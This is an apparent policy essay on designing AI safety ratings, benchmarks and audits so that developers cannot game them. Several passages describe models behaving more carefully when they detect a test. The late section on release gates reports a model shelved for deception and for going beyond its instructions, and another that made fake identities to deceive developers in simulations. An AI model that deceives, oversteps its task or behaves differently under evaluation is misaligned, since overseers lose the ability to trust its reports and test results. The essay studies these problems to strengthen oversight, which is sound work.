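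Suppose a Very Good rating allows at most 120 bad answers out of 12,000, and a developer has five equally safe versions of a chatbot that would each average 126 over many sets of prompts. Each version has about a 31% chance of passing on any one set. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The true figure would be lower because versions of the same chatbot would make many of the same mistakes. Testing the passing version again on new prompts would usually show that it had been lucky, because it would again have only a 31% chance of passing.

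An AI system could score well on AILuminate without being safer. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on test runs among the safeguards that MLCommons did not adopt. Developers can't publish results from the online practice test under the MLCommons name, but they can use them internally to decide which version to submit.

A company could also get a better grade by submitting a more careful system than the one it sells. In the published grades, two Mistral models were Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their answers. The filter appears to have reduced harmful answers, but only customers who use it benefit. MLCommons treats a system with any change to its instructions, settings or filters as a different system, and it forbids companies to advertise a grade for a system that MLCommons has not tested. A company that breaks this rule risks a permanent ban.

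MLCommons checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations, but outsiders have ways to detect whether a developer has replaced the tested system with a different one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 prompts to each of 16 online services, compared the answers with earlier ones from known models, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. A rater could use the same method to check whether a product on sale still behaves like the system that earned the grade.

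### A product that may notice the test

An AI model may detect signs that a request comes from a tester and respond more cautiously than usual, even if its developer didn't intend this. This problem doesn't arise when assessors rate a building's energy use from its plans or crash-test a car.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated the problem by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. Some runs included this instruction with every prompt, and others only with certain prompts. Selective caution could be detected because a model handled hard prompts safely but failed easier ones. Caution on every prompt was harder to detect because the model looked like an ordinary, careful one, so the researchers also compared it with its own earlier results. Together, the two checks caught nearly all the altered runs.

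These were easy cases because the models were following an instruction. The researchers did not try their checks on a model trained to evade them, and the experiment doesn't show how often models change their behaviour without being told to.

The effect on grades would depend on which models behave more carefully when tested. If all chatbots became slightly more careful, as nursing homes did around inspections, their grades would be too high but might still rank them correctly. If only the most capable models recognised the test and became more careful, they could score higher than models that are safer in ordinary use.

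### Safer, or just more capable?

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues warned that companies could present such a model as a safety advance. They scored 26 chat models on general ability, using tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general ability.

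| Test | What earns a higher safety score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

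About half of the safety tests the researchers examined tracked general ability closely, so a developer could raise its score on those by training a bigger model. A higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, may reflect a real improvement. But more capable models also knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the higher score was no evidence that the overall risk had fallen.

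The models in that study are now old, so the figures may have changed. Even then, the argument applied less to tests like AILuminate, where a model's score depends on refusing harmful requests. More capable models did slightly worse on the jailbreak tests, the closest equivalents in the table.

Another problem, found in later work on refusal tests, is that one score can mix several kinds of behaviour. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, a single underlying trait explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three traits explained 77%. The researchers labelled the three traits strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A model's strictness barely predicted its truthfulness.

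*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five tests into one score. Four of the tests concern harmful requests. Average pass rates on three of these are already 92% to 94%, which leaves little room to distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, still separates the models, but their answers don't fit a single tendency to refuse.

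Of the 398 HarmBench prompts in the analysis, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A chatbot that helped with every chemical and biological request but refused everything else would score 86%, while one that reproduced every copyrighted text but refused everything else would score 75%. Few people would call the first chatbot safer, despite its higher score. AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so a careful buyer could at least see the difference.

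*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds significant technical shortcomings in the field. It recommends, among other things, that designers work out what a test cannot measure.

### What hidden prompts and outside testers can fix

Keeping prompts secret makes it much harder to train on them. But testing a chatbot online requires sending the prompts to its developer or a hosting company, and either could record them. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. It keeps reserve prompts that it can swap into the official test, and a chatbot that does noticeably worse on them has probably overfitted. This works only if the reserve prompts are as hard as the ones they replace, and the same issue makes *AIR-BENCH Live* difficult to interpret.

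Selective submission is easier to prevent if the tester chooses what to test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its prompts private, tests each new release and publishes every result, so a developer can't hide a bad one. By late 2026 it had reports on 78 models. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse also include attacks spread over several messages, whereas each attack in AILuminate's main test is a single message.

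A chatbot that resists fixed prompts may be much more vulnerable to attacks that adapt to its replies. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a testing company, in which the success rate of such an attack rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A Very Good grade on fixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would resist a determined expert. MLCommons has since released a draft test of resistance to such attacks, but it covers mainly open models and its report doesn't name them, so buyers can't yet use it to choose between products.

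Testing the product as customers receive it addresses the gap between the system tested and the one sold. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its researchers test chatbots with the usual protections switched on, using accounts set up for children and teenagers where possible. They ask single questions and hold longer conversations, and they finish the assessment whether or not the company cooperates. The programme gets some of its funding from companies whose products it rates, though it says they have no control over the results.

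Keeping prompts secret doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, because secret prompts can still look artificial. Common Sense Media bases some of its tests on real conversations between children, which may make those tests harder to distinguish from normal use. Comparing a chatbot's answers under test with its answers to real users would be a more direct check, but an auditor would need access to the company's records.

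## How should points be weighted and combined so that cheap credits cannot buy a high tier?

A rater can sometimes prevent developers from earning a high tier with easy credits by changing how the points add up, without adding tests. In the hypothetical rating for AI developers, a developer could get Gold by publishing a safety framework and its system prompts and signing pledges. The table shows the easiest route to Gold under those rules and under three alternatives.

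| Rule for Gold | Cheapest route | Cost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points from any credits | Framework, pledges, prompts | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 points, and external tests are compulsory | External tests, pledges, prompts | 7 | 10.5 |
| Points equal risk removed, and Gold needs 20 | Secure weights | 12 | 20 |
| At least one credit in every domain | Secure weights, external tests, and either pledges or prompts | 18.5 | 30 or 30.5 |

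All three alternatives work much better than the original, but each has a drawback.

### Compulsory external tests

External tests cost 6 units and earn 3 points, so a developer needs 4 more points for Gold. It can get them most cheaply by signing the pledges and publishing the prompts, for 1 unit. The developer removes seven times as much risk as before.

The developer is still chasing points. It skips the framework, which removes some risk, and signs the pledges, which remove none. If the tests were compulsory but earned no points, like LEED's prerequisites, the developer would need all three documents as well as the tests. It would then pay 8 and remove 11.5 units of risk.

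The drawback is rigidity. A developer that secures its weights and publishes a framework has 7 points and has removed 21 units of risk, twice as much as the developer that earns Gold at the lowest cost, but it doesn't get Gold because it skipped the tests. LEED's latest version is similarly rigid about Platinum, which a project can no longer reach on points alone.

A prerequisite also needs a strict definition. If the rater accepted a token review that a friendly tester would do for 1 unit, Gold would again require 2 units.

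### Points that match the risk

Suppose instead that each credit earns as many points as the units of risk it removes. The pledges earn nothing, the prompts 0.5, the framework 1, external tests 10 and secure weights 20. If Gold requires 20 points, a developer has to secure its weights to reach it, because everything else adds up to only 11.5.

The developer still looks for the easiest way to earn points, but each point it earns now removes a unit of risk. Chasing points becomes useful, as it did when LEED gave more points for energy metering.

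But the rater has to know how much risk each credit removes. If it wrongly believed that external tests removed 20 units, those tests alone would earn Gold. Developers would pay 6 and remove only 10 units, half of what the rater intended. They would tend to find such mistakes even without looking for them, because an overvalued credit earns more points for its price than it should.

Rough estimates are good enough when the useful measures are far more useful than the rest. Suppose the rater gave 2 points for the framework, 1 for the prompts, 5 for the tests and 10 for securing the weights. It would overvalue the framework fourfold relative to securing the weights. But if Gold required 10 points, the developer would still have to secure its weights, because the other credits add up to 8.

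Even a rough estimate may be impossible for some AI risks. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where experts can make them, and think cybersecurity is promising because people already report many attacks. But they say estimates for some other risks have unacceptably large error bars. They consider the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate, and think damage to fundamental rights may never be quantifiable.

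Adding up the risk removed also assumes that each measure works independently. Suppose external tests lead a developer to improve its safeguards, but a thief who steals the weights can remove those safeguards. The tests then reduce risk less at a developer with poor security, so no fixed number of points for tests would be right for every developer.

### Grading by the weakest domain

A rater can also stop strength in one domain from making up for weakness in another. In the invented example, the five credits fall into paperwork, testing and security. If Gold requires at least one credit in each, the cheapest way to earn it costs 18.5 and removes at least 30 units of risk.

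That is the best result in the table, but the rule can require work that achieves nothing. A developer that has paid for external tests and secured its weights has removed 30 units of risk but still lacks Gold, which it can get by signing the pledges.

The same rule would greatly change the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades. The last column of the table shows a compromise, in which a company keeps its average grade unless the average is more than two steps above its grade in its weakest domain.

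| Company | Average of domains | Weakest domain | Average, at most two steps above the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | C |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Grading by the weakest domain would prevent a company from getting a C by disclosing a lot while having no credible plan for controlling highly advanced AI. But it would also give six of the nine companies the same F, even though Meta has only one F, for existential safety, and Mistral has five. Meta's overall grade wouldn't change even if it greatly improved its risk assessment and governance.

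It would also make the whole grade depend on existential safety, the area where companies know least about what would work. The reviewers called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". A company that sees no way to raise an F may stop trying.

The compromise keeps most of the distinctions and still lowers three grades. The limit of two steps is arbitrary, and a limit of three would have lowered none. A rater that uses such a limit should set it before seeing the results. Whether or not it uses a limit, it should print the weakest domain next to the overall grade, which takes little extra work.

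### When changing the weights can't help

In the invented example, the rater always knows whether a developer did the work, but real raters usually see only signs of it, such as a document or a test result. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can still get people to put in the right kind of effort.

Their example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating or copying is therefore the fastest way to raise a single mark. But matching an hour of studying on both would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying is the faster way to raise both.

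The teacher has to decide how much each of the two marks counts. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 2.4 points, while an hour of studying raises it by only 2. If every hour of effort adds the same number of points, the test must count for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade to keep cheating or copying from beating studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes split evenly between them would match an hour of studying on both marks, so no weighting would work.

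A simple weighted sum is enough to get people to do the work if no other mix of activities would raise every measured score by at least as much with less effort. If such a mix exists, no rule that rewards higher scores can get them to do the work, however elaborate.

Leapfrog's old questions about hand hygiene probably failed this condition, because writing a protocol is easier than getting every nurse and doctor to wash their hands. Changing the weight of the questions would only have changed how much hospitals were rewarded for writing protocols. The only remedy was to measure something that a protocol alone couldn't improve.

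The result also suggests looking for measures that all improve when an AI developer manages risk well. Such a developer should do better on unfamiliar test prompts, have fewer serious incidents, and have staff who can explain what would stop a release. A developer could fake any one of these, but faking all of them might take more effort than managing the risk.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory does not fully fit tiered ratings. It assumes that people have a fixed amount of effort and use all of it because a higher score always benefits them. A developer that already has Gold gains nothing from further points and can stop. The right weights can steer its effort towards useful work, but how much of that work it does still depends on the threshold.

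### Give less weight to what some can fake better than others

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that the weight a rater gives a measure should depend on how much companies differ in their ability to inflate it, not just on how easy it is to inflate. If every company can inflate a measure by 10 points, readers can subtract 10 from every score and lose no information. But when some companies are better at inflating it than others, readers can't tell a good company from one that is good at inflating its score.

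In Ball's model, a company inflates a measure in proportion to how much the measure counts. Suppose a careful company deserves 60 and can't inflate its score. A less careful company deserves 50 but inflates by 20 points when the measure has full weight, so it reports 70 and ranks first. At half weight it inflates by 10, and the two tie at 60. At quarter weight it inflates by 5 and reports 55, so the careful company correctly ranks first.

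Giving a measure less weight therefore makes it more reliable. The most accurate score underweights the measures that companies differ most in their ability to inflate, and gives extra weight to others so that the score is right on average. For AI companies, how well a framework is written may deserve less weight, since a large company with policy lawyers can polish a document far more easily than a small one.

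Lowering a measure's weight works only if readers can't reverse it. Once the lower weight has made the measure more accurate, readers who see the separate results will want to rely on it more, and companies will expect this and start inflating it again. Ball's rater avoids this by publishing only the total. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) studies the simpler case of a single measure, where readers do better if they can commit in advance to relying on it less than they will later want to.

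This is an argument against publishing the result for every credit, which outsiders need to see where a company's points came from, but it isn't a strong one for AI ratings today. Ball's rater knows how quality and the ability to inflate vary across companies, and assumes that the two are unrelated. Nobody has such figures for AI companies, so hiding the details would certainly reduce outside scrutiny in return for a speculative gain. Ball's model also aims only to predict quality accurately, and leaves out the hope that a rating will improve it.

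### A pass mark above the real standard

Carmakers have fitted some vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during official tests. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test when the tested party can secretly cheat in this way. Cheating can involve the expense of the technology, the risk of a fine and damage to the company's reputation, and these burdens grow with the size of the lie.

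One proposed solution is to set the pass mark above the score at which a system is safe enough. Suppose a chatbot is safe enough at a true score of 60, a pass is worth 10 units to its developer, and each point of exaggeration costs 1 unit. If the pass mark is 60, a developer whose chatbot deserves 51 will fake the missing 9 points. If the pass mark is 70, a developer whose chatbot deserves 59 would have to spend 11 units to gain 10, so it won't exaggerate. A developer whose chatbot deserves 62 can still pass by spending 8 units on exaggeration. The higher mark therefore passes all the chatbots that are safe enough and no others.

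Under this method, the developer at 62 passes only by exaggerating, so an honest developer with the same chatbot fails. A rater using it would reward willingness to cheat, at least among developers that are already safe enough.

It also works only if faking is expensive. If a point of exaggeration cost 0.1 units, the pass mark would have to be 160, but the scale ends at 100. The regulator's best option would then be to set the pass mark as high as possible and pass some substandard products at random to give their makers less reason to fake, a policy no safety rater could defend to the public.

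If faking a good result costs nothing, readers learn nothing from a test unless they can detect the faking. This may be roughly what happens when an AI system recognises a test and behaves better during it, since its developer pays nothing extra. Raising the pass mark would not help much in that case. The rater would do better to spend its money on detecting differences between how the system behaves in tests and in ordinary use.

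### How fine should the grade be?

A continuous score keeps rewarding developers for additional points after they reach a tier. Suppose each point represents one unit of risk removed and earns a developer 0.7 units in extra sales. External testing and securing weights both cost 0.6 units per point, so the developer does both and removes 30 units of risk. If reaching Gold at 20 points were the only reward, the developer would stop after securing its weights. A continuous score also gives developers no reason to bunch at a threshold.

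Tiers can make a weak incentive effective by concentrating it in a single reward. If each point were worth only 0.5, a continuous score would give developers no reason to earn any credit, because every credit costs more than that per point. A Gold label worth 13 units would still justify the cost of securing the weights. Tiers also attract more participants, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen argued. They also avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports: in the July index, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a difference too small to guide a sensible buyer's choice.

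Falsification is another reason for finer grades, but only if readers can detect it. In that case, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a pass-fail test is no longer enough. With more grades, readers can mark down a suspicious result a little at a time, which makes faking less worthwhile. In an earlier version of their work, *Test Design Under Falsification*, the best test has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades.

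A similar approach would suit AI ratings. A firm minimum would determine who fails, and a score with its margin of error would show how far the rest are above that minimum. Governments that want to name a tier in a contract could still set their own cut-off.

### Formula or judgement?

A published formula lets a company see why it lost points and lets outsiders check whether the rater treated every company alike. The AI Safety Index relies on experts' judgement instead, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic's weaker pause pledge lowered its rating.

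However, companies can game a formula more easily than an expert's judgment. An expert can notice that a long framework commits a company to very little, while the same framework may get full marks on a checklist.

Keeping the formula secret is an unreliable compromise. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out much of a rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their model to parties who want only a good chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule.

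A rating can publish how it scores answers while keeping its test questions secret, as MLCommons does by publishing AILuminate's thresholds and hiding the prompts. A rating of companies could similarly publish its weights and let experts lower a score, but not raise it, when a company has met the wording of a credit but not its purpose. The experts would have to publish their reasons, or the adjustment would be as hard to trace as the index's grades are now.

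### When everyone has full marks

Once every developer earns full marks on a measure, it raises all their scores without requiring any improvement. Dropping the measure solves that, but then grades from different years mean different things. Developers may also abandon a useful practice once it stops earning points.

A rater can keep the practice going by making it a prerequisite. Suppose every developer in the invented example now publishes its system prompts. The rater makes this compulsory for any tier and stops giving points for it. The framework and the pledges together earn only 5 points, so a developer that wants Gold also needs external tests. Gold now costs 8 in total and removes 11.5 units of risk, whereas before it cost 2 and removed 1.5.

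This happens only if the rater keeps the threshold at 7. If it lowers the threshold to 5 to make up for the 2 lost points, the framework and pledges are enough again. Developers would no doubt ask for the lower threshold on grounds of fairness.

People who want to know whether the industry is getting safer have the most need for comparable grades, but they don't need the rating to stay the same forever. When the rules change, the rater can grade every company under both the old and new rules for one round, which separates changes in the companies from changes in the test. That is more work, but much less than running two ratings permanently.

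### What to do with a blank

AI raters will often find that a company has said nothing about a measure, and the obvious ways of handling this can make it even easier to reach a high tier with cheap credits. In the invented rating, Gold requires 7 of the 14 points. If a developer says nothing about external tests or security, the rater might grade it on only the other 7 points and require half of those. The pledges and prompts would then be enough for Gold, which would cost 1 unit and remove 0.5 units of risk, a worse result than under the original rules.

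Filling in the average score for the missing measures is no better. If half of all developers have done each of these measures, the average is 3.5 points, and adding the points for pledges and prompts again brings the silent developer up to Gold.

Scoring a blank as zero removes that reward, but it may be unfair. A developer can have good reasons not to describe its security in public, and readers would take a low grade to mean it had failed when nobody had checked. The Florida ruling against Leapfrog shows the legal trouble a rater can get into by presenting such a grade as a finding about safety. Withholding the whole grade avoids a false claim, but a developer that expects an F could then leave items blank to avoid being graded.

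The least bad choice is probably to treat missing evidence as missing. A developer that refuses to disclose anything about external tests or security couldn't get Gold, and the rater would print "not disclosed" beside those measures. The developer would get a lower grade based on the remaining credits, with a clear statement of what they left out. Developers then couldn't reach a high tier by withholding evidence, and the rater wouldn't accuse anyone of a failure it hasn't seen. A weak developer could still hide how weak it is, which no method can prevent without an inspection.

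### A label or a release gate?

A release gate is a test that a product must pass before anyone can buy it, whereas a label leaves the decision to the buyer. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

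A gate prevents a strength, such as working well without human help, from making up for a failure. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at this than GPT-6 Astra. That would have made it more useful, and also more dangerous if it ignored the limits of its task.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, shows how a combined safety score could hide such a failure. OpenAI says it resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example creating fake identities to deceive software developers. An average of the two results might have shown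 no change.

Gates make most sense when the people at risk didn't choose the product. A business that buys a cheap chatbot rated D can accept its bad tax advice, but if the chatbot attacks other people's computers, the victims never saw the rating. Caputo and colleagues say that developers shouldn't deploy a system if they can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

A gate that blocks a product withholds its benefits along with its harms, though, and it doesn't show which of the products that pass is safest. Like a tier, it can also give a developer under pressure to launch a reason to aim for the bare minimum. Requiring a model to be no worse than the last one would be a particularly poor standard if the last one had serious faults.

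OpenAI decides whether the model it wants to sell is safe enough to release. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company doesn't deploy models with highly dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, overseen by a board committee. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but thinks governments should make such decisions, because the financial incentive to release the best model is so strong. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic.

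The decision had a downside for OpenAI because it came the day before its developer conference. It is therefore better evidence that the gate works than a promise in a framework would be. It doesn't show that the gate would hold if the next failure were less obvious or a competitor were further ahead.

Stopping a release also leaves the company with the model. Jackson says OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and notes that OpenAI's models have caused incidents from inside the company before. OpenAI has therefore moved some gates earlier in the process. It requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. It also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

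A rating could give credit for a gate, as the invented rating does for external tests that can delay a release. OpenAI wouldn't earn that credit just for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reported tests were its own. A rater also couldn't rely on counting the models a developer had stopped, because a developer whose models were all safe would have stopped none. The rater would have to find out what the gate tests, who can overrule it, and whether anyone has.

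## Who should check an AI safety grade, and how could anyone tell that it tracks risk?

Nobody can tell from a company's website whether its staff follow its safety framework, or who can override its release checks. To find out, an auditor needs internal records, interviews and access to models that the public can't use. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose rank audits by how much of this evidence the auditor sees and how much they take on trust.

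### What the auditor sees at each level

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When it could be ready (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Now |
| 2, moderate | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
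| 3, high | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 audit might last three weeks. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it can't establish whether staff do what the documents describe, and it would miss anything the company set out to hide.

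At level 2, the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests instead of reading about them, and confirm that they examined the model on sale. They can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. They could report, for example, that the company followed its release gate for a particular launch. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that this might cost $1 million or more, and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

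They put the best practice as of January 2026 at level 1. Most outside assessors worked only with public information and public products. Companies that gave more access did so under confidential contracts, negotiated one at a time, and could influence what the assessors examined, when they examined it and what they published. The AI Safety Index would fall below level 1 because it relies on public material and an unchecked survey.

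Levels 3 and 4 cannot yet be achieved, partly because auditors lack the tools. They would need a dependable way to account for a company's computing power, because otherwise the company could train a model without telling them. They would also need to examine model weights without creating a new way to steal them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small models not in commercial use. Level 4 would need hardware that can prove what it has run.

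The necessary institutions are also missing. At level 3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body has to be able to inspect it.

Even a thorough audit can mislead people if it covers the wrong thing. A company's main chatbot may be well protected while a version built for one customer, or a research model that only staff use, has far weaker safeguards. A company may also guard its public service carefully but leave its model weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess whole companies. A rater that can't do this should at least state what its grade covers.

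### An 80 that nobody checked and a 68 that somebody did

Suppose one company scores 80 out of 100 after a three-week audit, and another scores 68 after an eight-month one. The short audit is typically off by 25 points and the long one by 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first company has about a 21% chance of really deserving less than 60, and the second has about a 2% chance. A buyer who wants the best likely result would choose the first company, but a hospital that can't accept anything below 60 should choose the second.

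The short audit probably overrates companies more often than it underrates them, because companies are happy to point out strengths that an auditor has overlooked but less eager to point out weaknesses. The first company is therefore more likely to deserve a score below 80 than above it, and the 21% is probably too low.

Each buyer needs both the grade and the assurance level to choose sensibly. If a rater published only the grade, a company could improve its grade by asking for a shallower audit. Publishing only the level would let a company advertise a "level 2 audit" even if that audit had found terrible safeguards. Combining the two into one score would be worse, because a company could make up for bad safeguards by paying for a thorough audit.

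### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses one?

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to grade that company leniently. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of a new California law that lets approved auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think a rule like this is necessary but too weak, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

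*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which then pays the auditors. It would also cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one developer. The cap would be hard to set. Other professions commonly start to worry about a firm's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees, but an auditor that worked only for five leading AI companies would get 20% from each on average. Under the fund, the regulator would have to decide how much auditing each company needs, and if it were short of money, it might buy shallow audits for everyone.

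Organizations that check AI companies can depend on them for computing as well as audit fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of tokens in its inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face. Tokens are the units in which AI companies charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for the credits. The amount is more than the low estimate for an entire level 1 audit. A non-profit that needs this much computing to investigate has few places to get it, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient with anyone.

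A company can also shop for a good result by hiring the auditor with the narrowest methods, or by commissioning several audits and publishing the best, much as a developer can test five versions of a chatbot and submit the one that happens to score best. Standard contracts help by fixing the auditor's access and right to publish in advance, so there is less to bargain over. ARI would go further once enough auditors exist, with the developer choosing one auditor for each kind of risk and the government assigning another. Any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. ARI lists five kinds of risk, so one developer could have up to ten auditors, all with access to its secrets.

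### Who counts as an auditor?

A grade means little if anyone can set up as an auditor, and the usual solution is accreditation. But strict rules could leave almost nobody to do the audits, because many of the people who understand these systems best own shares in AI companies or have recently left one. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings. Recent employees could advise on narrow technical questions.

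Accreditation can also repeat the problem it is meant to solve, because an audit firm could have an excellent conflict-of-interest policy and still do careless audits, just as a hospital could have a hand-washing protocol that its staff ignore. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that inspects the audits themselves and can withdraw accreditation, like the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. ARI proposes that government examiners permanently do some of the examinations, so that the regulator can compare their findings with the private auditors'.

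Using government assessors may be simpler. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are only about five leading American laboratories, and that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private profession built from nothing. ARI agrees for the early years but expects the number of developers, products and risks to exceed what government staff can handle.

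### Checks without warning

A company that knows when an auditor is coming can temporarily improve its practices. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at level 4, and these would be difficult to arrange. A company that protects its model weights properly can't admit strangers at short notice, so inspectors would need security clearance beforehand. Unannounced inspections also wouldn't fully solve the problem, since nursing homes added staff around inspections that were supposed to be a surprise.

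Choosing records at random is less disruptive than a surprise visit. Suppose a company skips its own safety review for 2% of the thousands of changes it makes to its products. An auditor who picks 150 changes at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one that nobody reviewed.

Checking a company's records works only if staff made them at the time and can't rewrite them later. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require audits, on the grounds that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. Keeping these records takes storage and staff time, and employees may write less candidly if they expect an auditor to read them. If a company refuses without a good reason to hand over records, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an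 unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### When should a grade lapse?

A chatbot can become more dangerous without a new model if, for example, its developer connects it to a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major launch, and monitor the chatbot's behaviour continuously.

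Nobody has agreed how much an AI system can change before it needs a new safety grade. A company might put off a useful safety fix to keep its certificate if every change cancelled the grade, but if only new models needed a new grade, it could loosen a filter the day after the audit. The rater could let companies make changes immediately but mark the grade "changed since audit" until someone has run a short retest, though it would have to pay for many retests.

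A serious incident is another reason to doubt an old grade. But if every reported incident automatically lowered the grade, companies could look safer by keeping quiet, like the nursing homes that didn't report residents' falls. Under ARI, incident reports and whistleblowers can trigger an examination instead of an automatic penalty. A rater could similarly mark the grade "under review", lower it only for what the examiner finds, and lower it most for an incident the company had concealed. Readers would be left with some uncertainty during the examination, possibly just when they most wanted an answer.

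### Certificates in law

Several American bills would give outside auditors an official role. The best-known model comes from Fathom, a non-profit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* says that a company would volunteer for certification by an independent verification organisation, which would check that the company met a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety. In return, the company would get protection from certain legal risks. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that legislators introduced such bills in at least four states. Fathom compares the idea to the safety certificates that Underwriters Laboratories has long given light bulbs.

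LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill, which Fathom sponsored, with a legal presumption that could have protected developers when someone sued over a certified model. By July 2026 the presumption was gone, and the bill had come close to creating an official tiered rating. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission that would have written a minimum standard and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it. A supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked that careful developers could prove they had done more than the minimum. TechNet, a trade association, objected that a California-only definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules.

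Governor Gavin Newsom signed a simpler version on September 9, 2026, without the commission or the two tiers. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verification organisation, and no company has to hire one. If someone sues a company for harm, an audit of the company is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

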